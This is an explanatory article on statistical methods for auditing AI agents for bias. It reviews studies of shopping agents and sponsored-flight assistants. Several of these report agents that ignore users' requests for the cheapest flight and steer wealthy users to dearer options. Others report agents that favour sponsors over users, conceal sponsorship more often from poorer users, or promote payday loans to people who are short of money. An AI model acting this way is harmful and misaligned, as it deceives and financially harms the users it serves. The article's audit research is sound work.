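Priyanshu and colleagues found that when users stated no price preference, personal data moved wealthy users' recommendations up the catalogue's price ranking by 35.9 percentile points and poor users' recommendations down by 2.4. The interval for poor users ran from −5.7 to +1.0, which includes zero, so the agents may not have steered them at all in that condition.

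### Six groups spread more than two runs

Audits often cover more than two groups, and a natural summary is the spread between the highest and lowest price in each matched set. Chance alone produces a larger spread when there are more groups, so comparing this spread with the difference between two identical runs is misleading. Two dice differ by about 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by about 4.1. Similarly, if repeated runs differ by $20 on average, the highest and lowest prices among six groups will differ by about $45 from chance alone.

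Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft of AgentFairBench, their test of agents' decisions. They found a spread 2.4 times the noise floor and took it for a substantial disparity. They then proved that, with no group effect, the expected spread across k groups is

E[R_k] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

F(x) is the chance that a single price is x or less. The expression in brackets is the chance that x lies between the lowest and the highest of k prices, so adding it up over all x gives the average distance between them. For noise that follows a bell curve, the results are:

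| Number of groups | Spread relative to a two-run difference | Spread from noise alone if two runs differ by $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | $20 |
| 3 | 1.50 | $30 |
| 4 | 1.82 | $36 |
| 6 | 2.25 | $45 |
| 10 | 2.73 | $55 |

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If an agent recommends business class at random 10% of the time, two runs give different answers in 18% of cases, but the answers for six groups don't all match in 47% of cases.

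To correct this, Morla and colleagues use the repeats to estimate how noisy each matched set is, simulate six scores that differ only by that noise, and measure their spread. They divide the observed spread by the simulated one, so a ratio above 1 means the groups differ more than expected from noise alone. Estimating the noise separately for each set matters in shopping, where it might be 20 cents for toothpaste and $100 for televisions. In their data, 32 of 40 results were above the noise floor with the faulty comparison, and 10 were with the corrected one.

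A mismatch in the number of runs can also hide a difference. The audit of brand recommendations by persona combines ten runs per persona when it compares personas, but only five runs on each side when it measures the noise floor. Lists combined from more runs will probably overlap more, because each comes closer to including every brand the agent suggests. Using five runs per persona in both comparisons would avoid this.

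### The shuffle test

A large spread doesn't show that the agent consistently favours anyone, since a different group might come out on top each time. Morla and colleagues test for consistency by shuffling the group labels within each matched set:

1. Calculate each group's average price across all requests, and take the difference between the highest and lowest averages.
2. Within each request, reassign the prices to the groups at random.
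3. Recalculate the difference between the highest and lowest group averages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles).

A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the group labels and recalculates the difference between groups. If the groups make no difference to the agent, every assignment of labels is equally likely, so the real difference should look like the shuffled ones. A small p-value means that shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the real one. The test doesn't assume that outcomes are normally distributed. Shuffling only within each request avoids mixing prices for different products, such as a $50 toaster and a $900 laptop.

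The average spread within each request can't serve as the test statistic, because shuffling the group labels doesn't change it. If three users see flights at $180, $200 and $230, the spread is $50 whichever label goes with each price, so p would always be 1. The group averages do change, because a group that often had the highest price will usually have it less often after the shuffle.

With two groups, shuffling the labels just reverses the sign of some of the gaps. Priyanshu and colleagues used this version for their wealthy and poor personas.

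### Many groups and many products

An audit that compares six groups with a baseline on 20 products runs 120 tests. At the usual threshold of p = 0.05, an agent that treated everyone alike would still produce six false alarms on average. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, usually to 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit:

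limit for the i-th smallest p-value = (i ÷ number of tests) × 0.05

The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings. Suppose five tests give 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count as findings. The fourth would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold as a single test, but it exceeds its limit of 0.04. A stricter method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and would keep only the first result.

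Auditors should decide which tests to count before seeing the data, because the choice affects the result. Morla and colleagues changed their list of tests afterwards because two sets used overlapping data. They disclosed that this change reduced the number of findings that survived from six to four.

### What AgentFairBench found

AgentFairBench covers hiring, lending and medical triage but not shopping, so its results are useful here mainly as a demonstration of the method.

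The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. Each matched set presented the same file under six names, covering White, Black and Hispanic men and women. The models also received different instructions, such as deciding at once, reasoning first or simulating a panel discussion. This gave 34 combinations of model, task and instruction.

In most combinations, the six groups' scores were no further apart than noise would explain. Some runs of Llama were so consistent that there was too little noise for a meaningful ratio. In the 23 combinations where the ratio was usable, its median was 0.88. Only two combinations, both with Llama, had an interval entirely above 1, and the shuffle test found no consistent order among the groups in either.

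The shuffle test did find a consistent order in four other combinations, all in hiring and involving two of the Claude models and Llama. None had an unusually wide spread, but a small shift repeated across many files can produce a consistent order without one. White men's names had the lowest average scores in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale.

The shuffle test shows that the labels matter, but not which group differs or why. With only five names per group, a few particular names could be the cause. The direction of the gap is somewhat better supported than the individual p-values, because White men's names also came last overall on 12 profiles the researchers added later.

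More elaborate instructions didn't steadily widen the differences, although each decision was a single request to a model and no agent used real tools. The lending and triage results make a large effect unlikely but provide little evidence for or against a moderate one.

### When the test creates the gap

Like noise, the format of a test can produce what looks like bias. An earlier study of charitable aid found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If this were generally true, an auditor could reverse the verdict by changing the format.

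Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage, sending 40,726 requests to five models. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in sets of four. The ranking sets followed four designs:

- **Transparent:** the same application under four names, one for each race.
- **Irrelevant detail:** the same application with four different hobbies or neighbourhoods.
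- **Disguised:** four applications of different quality, with names rotated so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and position.
- **Placebo:** the disguised design with all four names from the same race and gender, split into meaningless groups. Any gap here must come from chance or a flaw in the design.

The reversal didn't appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In hiring, when models rated applications individually, those with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names (interval 0.002 to 0.092). In the disguised rankings, the difference was 0.008 positions (interval −0.044 to 0.060) after the researchers collected extra data.

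The design still greatly affected what the audit could measure. In the transparent design, the models constantly ranked all four applications equal, whether the applications differed by race or only by a hobby, so the ties don't show that the models were fair. The models never ranked all four equal in the disguised design, which made it the only ranking design that could reveal a preference between races.

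Being listed first also helped a candidate, by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the rankings. The difference is too uncertain to show that position matters more, so the paper's title, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, overstates the evidence. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, reordering the options changed 38–73% of some models' answers, while repeating the same test changed at most 4.2%. An auditor who measured only the variation between runs would have missed most of the instability. This is another reason for a shopping audit to show both groups the same pages.

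An audit can create a gap by testing the groups on different material. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instruction, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. But their schedule for assigning names had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications, which had also scored lower under the original wording. After they corrected the schedule, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names. A shopping audit would have the same flaw if it tested women mostly on cheap products and men mostly on expensive ones.

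Some design choices affect an audit's results no more than random variation between runs does, and the amount of that variation differs between models. But when Tonneau and colleagues reran GPT-5.2 on a sample of their prompts, its answers varied 5 to 18 times more between types of group signal than between runs. Chance therefore doesn't explain why names, dialects and stated identities gave conflicting results in their study.

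### How many requests are enough

An audit's power is its chance of detecting a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Auditors usually aim for 80%. For two groups and a threshold of 0.05, a standard approximation is

requests needed = (2.8 × standard deviation of the gap across requests ÷ gap to detect)²

In the earlier example, the standard deviation was $45. Detecting a $10 gap would take about 160 requests, and detecting a $5 gap about 635, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed. That audit made only 36 requests, so it could reliably detect only gaps of $21 or more.

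The formula counts requests, not repeats. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) points out that repeated queries to one model are not independent, so feeding their total number into an ordinary power formula gives misleading results. It recommends simulating the whole audit instead. Morla and colleagues did this for six groups, assuming that the agent disadvantages one of them by some fraction of the standard deviation between runs:

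| Matched sets | Repeats | Chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 | Chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 77% | 33% |
| 24 | 2 | 98% | 66% |
| 12 | 3 | 92% | 48% |

If two runs differ by $20 on average, a shift of 0.5 is about $9. Detecting it 97% of the time takes either 50 sets with two repeats each or 36 sets with three. The researchers prefer the second option because it takes about as many runs in total and gives a better estimate of the noise floor.

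Yes-or-no choices often need larger samples. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used between 766 and 2,500 pairs in the final stage of its tests and found differences of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The intervals for 17 of its 52 findings included zero, even though all 52 had passed the significance test. This is probably because the test used the pairing, while the interval method treated the two groups as unrelated samples.

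An auditor can check an audit's power by planting a known disparity in the results. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in their triage rankings and measured 0.48. When they planted 0.10, they measured 0.08, but the interval included zero, so their method works for large disparities but can miss small ones.

### Cheaper audits

When an auditor can query a model directly, cost is rarely an obstacle. Morla and colleagues put the cost of a full run of 1,080 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 at about $2.20. Larger models cost more, and live products limit how fast an auditor can work, so several methods are designed to get more information from each request.

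One way to tell a gap from chance is to reduce the noise in the agent's answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) gives both members of each pair the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Researchers can do this with models they run themselves, but according to Tonneau and colleagues, OpenAI's interface offered no such setting for GPT-5.2. Another way is to have the agent answer five times and keep the most common choice. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that this removed only 39% of the noise. It also no longer tests the agent that customers use, which answers once.

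Auditors can also stop early if the result is clear. But checking after every batch raises the risk of a false alarm, so *Biases in the Blind Spot* requires stronger evidence at the earlier stages.

In *adaptive querying*, the auditor uses the answers so far to choose the next question. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, train two small stand-in models that roughly reproduce those answers. One makes the gap between groups as large as the answers allow, and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor then sends the system the texts on which the stand-ins' outputs differ most, retrains the stand-ins, and stops when their two gaps are close.

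Hartmann and colleagues tested this on a system for detecting toxic comments that they had deliberately made biased. Their method needed 144 queries to estimate the difference in accuracy between groups to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. For an error of 0.05, it needed 80 queries compared with 452. On a second task, guessing people's professions from their biographies, it needed 148 compared with 212. The method requires a large pool of texts with known right answers and a system that returns scores. A shopping agent returns a list of products, and often no single list is right, so the method would need substantial changes.

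*Pooling* lets several auditors share the work. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) show how unreliable a single auditor's queries can be. They divided comments among 20 auditors, each of whom estimated the difference in how often a model flagged comments about two groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. When each auditor had a similar mix of comments, the middle 90% of the estimates spanned 0.14. When the mixes differed greatly, that range grew to 1.81, and many auditors were wrong about which group's comments were flagged more often.

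Averaging such estimates doesn't help, because it gives an auditor with three comments about a group as much weight as one with 300. Biswas and colleagues have the auditors add up their counts and calculate one gap from the totals. This gives the same result as a single auditor with all the comments would get, and nobody has to share private data.

But combining counts from different auditors can mislead. Suppose one auditor tests business trips with 90 women and 10 men, and the agent recommends a premium seat to 80% of each group. Another tests holidays with 10 women and 90 men, and the agent recommends a premium seat to 20% of each group. Neither auditor finds a gap, yet in the combined counts 74% of women and 26% of men get premium seats, only because the women took more business trips. This can't happen if every auditor sends each request once for each group.

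Pooling also relies on honest auditors. In a test with 20 honest participants, two others that submitted invented counts were enough to make a biased system look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore collect the counts in rounds and give less weight to auditors whose new reports don't fit their own earlier ones.

### A gap large enough to matter

With enough requests, an auditor can detect a gap of 50 cents, which few travellers would care about. Statistical significance shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation. Auditors should therefore decide beforehand how small a gap would be unimportant, and compare the whole confidence interval with that limit. If the limit is $10:

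| Interval for the price gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| $1 to $3 | There is a gap, but it is too small to matter |
| $15 to $40 | There is a gap, and it matters |
| −$3 to $27 | The audit can't tell |
| −$4 to $5 | Any gap is too small to matter |

An equivalence test aims for the result in the last row and usually uses a 90% interval. Vohra and Ravikiran set their limit for rankings at 0.067 positions, the largest penalty in the earlier study of charitable aid. Their audit found no significant difference in hiring, lending or triage. In hiring, they could rule out a penalty above 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, the audit could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so it could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the aid study.

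The right limit depends on what the user is buying. Researchers often report a standardised effect, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In Priyanshu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5's average effect was 0.26, but its gap in health insurance was $122 a month, or $1,464 a year.

A small average gap can also be large for a few users. An average gap of $5 could mean that every user in a group sees prices $5 higher, or that one in 100 sees a price $500 higher. In one of AgentFairBench's hiring tests, where average scores differed by less than three points out of 100, Claude Sonnet shortlisted 50% of applications with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. Those rates come from only 24 profiles, but small shifts in a score can have large effects near a cut-off. Similarly, if a shopping agent buys only its top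 choice and scores two flights almost equally, a slight shift could move a user from the $91 ticket to the $601 one.

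## Do agents recommend dearer options to people who seem wealthy?

Most of the agents that researchers have tested recommend more expensive options to users who seem wealthy. Priyanshu and colleagues ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users than to poor users who made the same requests, in every product category with enough valid results. In a second study from 2026, researchers told 23 models to favour sponsored airlines, and most of the models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more often to people with high-status jobs.

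### Three catalogues and 32 users

The Denver to Chicago flights were one of three catalogues. The second held 200 health insurance plans for one Colorado zip code, priced from $85 to $1,350 a month. The third held 200 doctoral programmes in computer science, with a net annual cost from −$20,000 (the programme pays the student) to $61,000.

Each of the 32 personas made 20 requests in every setting, one for each combination of five neutral remarks (such as "I need to make a decision soon") and four wishes. For flights, the wishes were for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, or one under $200. The remarks explained at most 0.2% of the variation in recommended prices, while the personas explained up to 37%.

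The experiment had 14 settings. In one, the agent saw only the request and the catalogue, and in another it also received the whole profile at the start. Six settings used the profile tool, five of them with one attribute blocked, and six used the inbox, with different limits on how many emails the agent could open. Excluding the setting with no personal data, 32 personas × 20 requests × 13 settings × 3 catalogues × 13 models comes to 324,480 trials.

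In each trial the agent searched the catalogue and returned five recommendations, and the researchers recorded their average price. The agent didn't have to look at the user's data, but with the profile tool, six of the 13 models looked up the user's finances in every trial.

### The gaps by model

The table shows the price gap when the agent could look up the full profile with the tool. Each figure compares the 16 wealthy personas with the 16 poor ones, who have the same mix of jobs, health, life events and neighbourhoods.

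| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Omitted |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | Omitted | Omitted |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | Omitted | Omitted |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
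| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

These figures are averages over all four wishes, including the price limit, which brought the gap close to zero for most capable models. The average gap for the other three wishes was therefore larger than the figures in the table.

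Within the Claude, GPT-5 and Qwen families, larger models had larger flight gaps, though GPT-5.5 had a slightly smaller gap than GPT-5. The two models with almost no flight gap seem to have avoided it for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials, which suggests that it lacked the skill to use the tool. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of trials but still recommended similar flights to everyone.

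The way the profile reached the agent also affected the results, but in different directions for different models. With the profile already in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's flight gap rose from $177 to $249, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from $198 to $136. Which of the two models showed the larger gap therefore depended on the method the audit used.

Models from different companies tended to recommend expensive options to the same personas. Correlations between the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.84 among the wealthy personas alone, so the similarity wasn't only due to separating rich from poor. A user who gets expensive suggestions from one company's agent would probably get them from another's.

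### Who moves from the baseline

On average, wealthy users' flights cost $85 more than flights for the same request without personal data, and poor users' flights cost $51 less, so the increase for wealthy users accounts for about 62% of the gap between the two groups. By the same comparison, wealthy users' insurance plans cost $172 a month more and poor users' plans cost $14 less, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

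A few very expensive options could exaggerate upward movement when it is measured in dollars, so Priyanshu and colleagues repeated the calculation using each option's rank in the catalogue instead of its price. The wealthy users' share of the movement rose to about 70% for flights and 96% for insurance.

When recommending insurance, these agents did little to steer poor users towards plans with thin coverage. They recommended nearly the same plans to poor users as to users they knew nothing about, and mostly moved wealthy users towards plans with lower deductibles and more comprehensive coverage. Poor users still ended up with less coverage than wealthy ones, but hiding their poverty from the agent would hardly have changed that.

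The baseline is the weakest part of this analysis. It rests on 182 to 214 trials per catalogue, compared with about 108,000 trials with a profile or inbox. Also, if an agent already suggests cheap flights to users it has no information about, it can't suggest much cheaper ones to poor users, so some of the imbalance may reflect the baseline.

The pattern differed for doctoral programmes, where recommendations became slightly cheaper for both groups when users stated no preference, by 3.2 percentile points for poor users and 1.0 for wealthy ones. Agents tended to suggest higher-ranked programmes to wealthy users and fully funded ones to poor users. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) reports a similar division in university recommendations. The universities that Mistral's model suggested had an average reputation score 41% lower for "low-class" profiles than for "high-class" ones, and other models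 showed the same tendency.

### Wealth inferred from emails

In the inbox trials, the agent had no profile of the user, but each persona had ten emails, two for each attribute. Wealthy and poor personas received emails with the same subject lines. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, a wealthy persona's email mentioned capital gains of $847,000 and a poor persona's mentioned wages of $31,400. The wealthy persona's "Neighborhood Newsletter" was about a homeowners' meeting in an area with a median home value of $2.1 million, while the poor persona's was about the renewal of a housing subsidy.

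When the agents could see only the subject lines, none of the 13 models had a significant gap. Once they could open all ten emails, the average flight gap was about a third of the gap with the profile tool. The gap was often largest when they could open only two:

| Flight gap when the agent could open | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emails | −$2 | −$1 | $0 | $1 |
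| Two | $248 | $175 | $149 | $68 |
| Four | $122 | $129 | $76 | $53 |
| Six | $111 | $112 | $86 | $37 |
| Eight | $67 | $83 | $53 | $17 |
| All ten | $59 | $91 | $41 | $23 |

Nine of the 13 models had a larger flight gap after two emails than after ten. Claude Opus 4.8 had a larger gap after two emails than with the complete profile.

Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the later emails dilute the financial ones, which Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always opened first. The way they built the personas probably increases this dilution. Because the five attributes vary independently, 30 of the 32 personas combine signs of comfort with signs of hardship, such as large capital gains and advice on avoiding eviction. In a real inbox, most signs of wealth would agree with one another, so later emails might reinforce the first ones. But a real inbox also contains thousands of messages that reveal nothing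 about money. The experiment shows that a couple of emails are enough to change what an agent recommends, but we can't predict from it how large the effect would be with a real inbox.

### Users who asked for the cheapest flight

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy personas and $128 for poor ones, a gap of $208. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were $21 and $20.

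The paper's discussion section describes the $208 as how much more the recommendation cost than the cheapest option, but it is the difference between the two groups. Wealthy users' lists exceeded the cheapest option by at least that much. Poor users' lists averaged $128 and came from the same catalogue, so wealthy users could have been given lists averaging $128 or less, but theirs cost $208 more than that.

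Gaps of $20 and $21 are much less serious. The recorded price is the average of five flights, so one flight that costs $100 more raises it by $20, and the first recommendation may still have been the cheapest ticket. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest flight gap overall, but it came close to treating the two groups alike when users stated what they wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not, and its gap remained even with a numerical price limit.

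### Helpful tailoring or disobedience

Priyanshu and colleagues use the term "adversarial delegation" for their finding that the agent uses private information against the user who shared it to get better help. They don't claim that the agent intends harm. They compare the agent to a seller who uses personal data to set a different price for each customer.

For a request such as "Find me a flight", the comparison with a seller who charges rich customers more for the same seat is open to challenge. The agents often recommended direct flights or better cabins to wealthy users, who would therefore get a better flight for the higher price. The researchers accept that many wealthy travellers would choose these options themselves.

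When a user asks for the cheapest flight, it is much harder to defend a more expensive recommendation as tailoring, because the user has said that price matters most. The models also rarely disclosed that they had passed over a cheaper flight.

When users asked for the most comfortable flight, both groups got more expensive recommendations than before, but wealthy users' flights still cost more than poor users'. If the more expensive flights were also more comfortable, the agents disobeyed poor users too, giving them less comfort than they had asked for, perhaps on the assumption that they couldn't afford it.

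The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim of betrayal than the paper's title, *Et Tu, Brute?*, suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly followed its estimate of the user's wealth over the user's instruction. For most of the other gaps, the agents assumed a preference that the user hadn't stated, and nobody knows how often those assumptions were correct.

### How far the results carry over to real users

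The personas had only two levels of wealth, high net worth and living paycheck to paycheck. Most people fall between them, and the gap in recommended prices between a teacher and an engineer may be far smaller than $198. But the profiles also mixed signals of wealth and poverty, which could have made the measured gap smaller than it would be for real users, since a wealthy person would seldom also work hourly shifts and face eviction.

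Each trial was a single request, so the user couldn't answer a question about their budget or complain about the price. The agents had neutral instructions that didn't mention profiling. The researchers didn't test long-term memory and used only US markets.

The main results exclude five of the 39 combinations of model and catalogue because the models, all from the Gemini family, often recommended items that didn't exist. The appendix still gives figures for these combinations, including a gap of $11,081 a year for Gemini 3 Flash on doctoral programmes. Fewer than half of the trials behind each figure were valid, so these figures shouldn't count as findings.

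The researchers also tested models through developer interfaces, not finished shopping products. OpenAI has said that the version they tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). That is a good reason not to assume that ChatGPT's users see the same price gaps, but it doesn't show that the product treats those users equally.

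### When the agent has something to sell

Companies may also pay for recommendations. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking website. The instructions named three sponsoring airlines, chosen at random in each trial, and asked the model to favour them without strictly requiring it. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model could choose between two economy flights with similar times, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $699.

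The model also received information about the user. High-status users had jobs such as neurosurgeon or partner at a consulting firm, while low-status users might work in a warehouse or be single parents. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, status and reasoning mode.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they recommended it to 64.1% of high-status users and 48.6% of low-status users.

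At the midpoints of the two price ranges, the sponsored flight costs about $750 more. If everyone followed the recommendations, high-status users would overpay by about $480 on average and low-status users by about $365. An auditor who reported only the gap of roughly $115 between the groups would miss most of the harm, because both groups would overpay by much more than that.

This result is also harder to defend as helpful tailoring than the one in the Denver to Chicago experiment. The two flights here were nearly alike, so the extra $750 didn't buy a better seat.

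The gap between high-status and low-status users varied widely across models. DeepSeek-R1 recommended the sponsored flight to 97% of high-status users and 35% of low-status users. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the difference was two percentage points. Three weaker models recommended the sponsored flight more often to low-status users, by at most nine percentage points.

The paper reports inconsistent rates for Gemini 3 Pro. The introduction gives 74% for high-status users and 27% for low-status users, the results section gives 0% for low-status users, and the appendix gives 65% for high-status users and 8% for low-status users. Only the appendix rates match both the 57-point difference and the 37% average that the paper also reports, so those are the rates to use.

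The appendix also compares two Google models. With reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended the sponsored flight to 78% of high-status users and 62% of low-status users, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended it to 73% and 11%. The gap between groups can therefore widen even when a model treats both better. Here it grew from 16 points to 62 because the newer model mostly stopped upselling low-status users but continued to upsell high-status users.

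Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Just Ask for a Table* with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. All ten recommended the sponsored flight more often to high-status users. If status made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. In three of the models, the difference was 21 to 24 percentage points, which was statistically significant for each model on its own.

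The measured rates depend on the judge that scores the replies. Maier and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each reply recommended the sponsored flight. When they gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges, the sponsored rate was 47%, 65% or 71%. Comparisons between users are more reliable than any single rate, provided the same judge scored all the replies.

### Dividing cost by wealth

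In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues tested whether the models responded more to the user's interests or to the website's. They told the models how much money the user had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the website would earn on the sponsored flight (1%, 10% or 20%). They then defined what each side gains from a ticket:

user's utility = V − c ÷ w

company's utility = B + r × c

V is the value of the flight to the user, c is its price and w is the user's wealth. B is the company's basic profit and r its commission rate. The researchers assumed that the two flights were equally valuable to the user, so V drops out of the comparison. The chance p that a model recommends the sponsored flight then follows

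ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β × (price of the cheaper flight − price of the sponsored flight) ÷ w + γ × r × price of the sponsored flight

Here α reflects how readily the model recommends the sponsored flight in general. A high β means the model recommends it less often when the extra cost is large relative to the user's wealth, and a high γ means the model responds to the commission. Most models responded more to the extra cost relative to the user's wealth than to the commission. But for 20 of the 22 models with a result in reasoning mode, the equation predicted choices only slightly better than assuming a constant recommendation rate would, so the coefficients are a rough guide.

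Dividing by wealth relies on the ethical assumption that the same overcharge harms a richer user less. Overpaying by $750 reduces utility by 0.75 for a user with $1,000, but by only 0.00375, or 200 times less, for a user with $200,000.

That is a reasonable measure of hardship, because $750 could be a poor user's rent. But it doesn't measure loyalty well, because the wealthy user also loses $750 and gets almost nothing for it, while the airline and the website gain. A model that upsold every wealthy user and no poor ones would get a high β and appear to serve its users' interests.

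Gemini 3 Pro came close to this in reasoning mode, with the highest β of all the models (2.57) and one of the largest differences between high- and low-status users. Claude 4.5 Opus had a β of zero only because it never recommended the sponsored flight. An auditor who thinks an agent owes every user the same loyalty should count the loss in dollars and leave wealth out of the formula.

Maier and colleagues tested the effect of stated wealth more directly, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Averaged over three commission rates, the model recommended the sponsored flight to:

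- 12% of users with $500
- 71% of users with $5,000
- 81% of users with $50,000
- 90% of users with $200,000

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by only a few points. The largest jump came between $500 and $5,000, where the user can first afford the sponsored flight. Much of the apparent effect of wealth therefore comes from whether the user can afford the flight at all. But the rate also rose between $50,000 and $200,000. Since $750 is a tiny share of the user's money at both levels, the rate should barely have changed if the model considered only that share. This suggests that the model also treats being rich as a reason to recommend the expensive flight.

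Maier and colleagues say that their baseline coefficient for this model, 0.81, closely matches the 0.86 in the original study. But the original figure appears to be a probability, while theirs is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%, so the agreement is weaker than they report.

### What reasoning changed

When models reasoned before answering, they recommended the sponsored flight, which was a bad deal, more often to high-status users. The rate rose by 17.5 points on average, with a margin of error of 10.4 points. For low-status users the rate fell by 9.0 points, but the margin of error was 10.5 points, so that drop may be due to chance.

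A possible reason is that DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave more weight to what the user could afford when they reasoned before answering. DeepSeek-V3's β coefficient was 0.04 when it answered directly and 0.87 when it reasoned first, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from −0.13 to 0.72. Giving affordability more weight favours the cheaper flight for a warehouse worker, but for a neurosurgeon it means price is no longer a reason to avoid the sponsored flight.

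This matters for shopping agents in general because many now reason before they recommend. It also means an audit with reasoning switched off, which is cheaper to run, could underestimate the difference between users.

### When poorer users get the sales pitch

In another experiment, the user asked the assistant to book the cheaper flight, and Wu and colleagues counted how often the model mentioned the sponsored flight anyway. With reasoning, Llama-4 Maverick mentioned it to 53% of low-status users and 31% of high-status users, and Qwen-3 Next to 55% and 31%. Without reasoning, the gap shrank to 13 points for Llama-4 Maverick and 2 points for Qwen-3 Next.

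Other models did the reverse. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the sponsored flight to 93% of high-status users and 66% of low-status users. When it did, it described the flight more favourably than the user's own choice in 34% of replies to high-status users and 3% of replies to low-status users. Models respond differently to users' apparent wealth, so an auditor has to test each one.

Some models also hid the flight's sponsorship more often from low-status users. With reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash hid it in 75% of replies that mentioned the flight to low-status users and 45% of those to high-status users. Of the 19 models compared, 14 hid it more often from low-status users, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. The labels for whether a reply hid the sponsorship are also unreliable. Maier and colleagues got concealment rates from 5% to 34% for the ten models they tested, depending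 on which judge labelled the replies.

For some products, sponsorship can harm poor users even if the model treats everyone the same. Wu and colleagues had users describe money troubles, such as being unable to pay the rent, to an assistant sponsored by payday lenders, which offer short, very high-cost loans. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lenders, while every other model tested recommended them at least 60% of the time. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted such loans in all 200 trials. Every user in these tests was short of money, so the tests can't show whether models treat rich and poor users differently. But people with savings rarely ask for help with the rent, so almost all the harm would fall on people without savings.

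### What each design can show about cause

In the study by Priyanshu and colleagues, wealthy and poor users made the same requests, chose from the same catalogue, and had the same mix of other attributes. The gap also nearly vanished when the researchers blocked the financial attribute. This is strong evidence that the agent's access to the user's finances caused the more expensive recommendations.

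A gap in recommendations between wealthier and poorer users doesn't show what the agents inferred from the users' finances. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which changing a price in the prompt also changed what a model assumed about unstated details. An agent that reads about capital gains might likewise assume that the user is travelling on business and recommend business class because an employer will pay. If so, telling the agent who is paying might remove the gap.

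The main comparison by Wu and colleagues is weaker evidence that status affects recommendations, because their high- and low-status users also travel for different reasons. The high-status users are mostly going to a concert, on holiday or to see friends, while the low-status users have urgent obligations, such as a problem with a landlord or a relative who needs care. A model might recommend a different flight to someone on holiday than to someone in an emergency, whatever their income. Maier and colleagues reused these requests, so their replication has the same weakness. Swapping the reasons in half of the trials, so that the neurosurgeon has the landlord problem and the warehouse worker is going to the concert, would separate the effect of status from the effect of the reason for travel.

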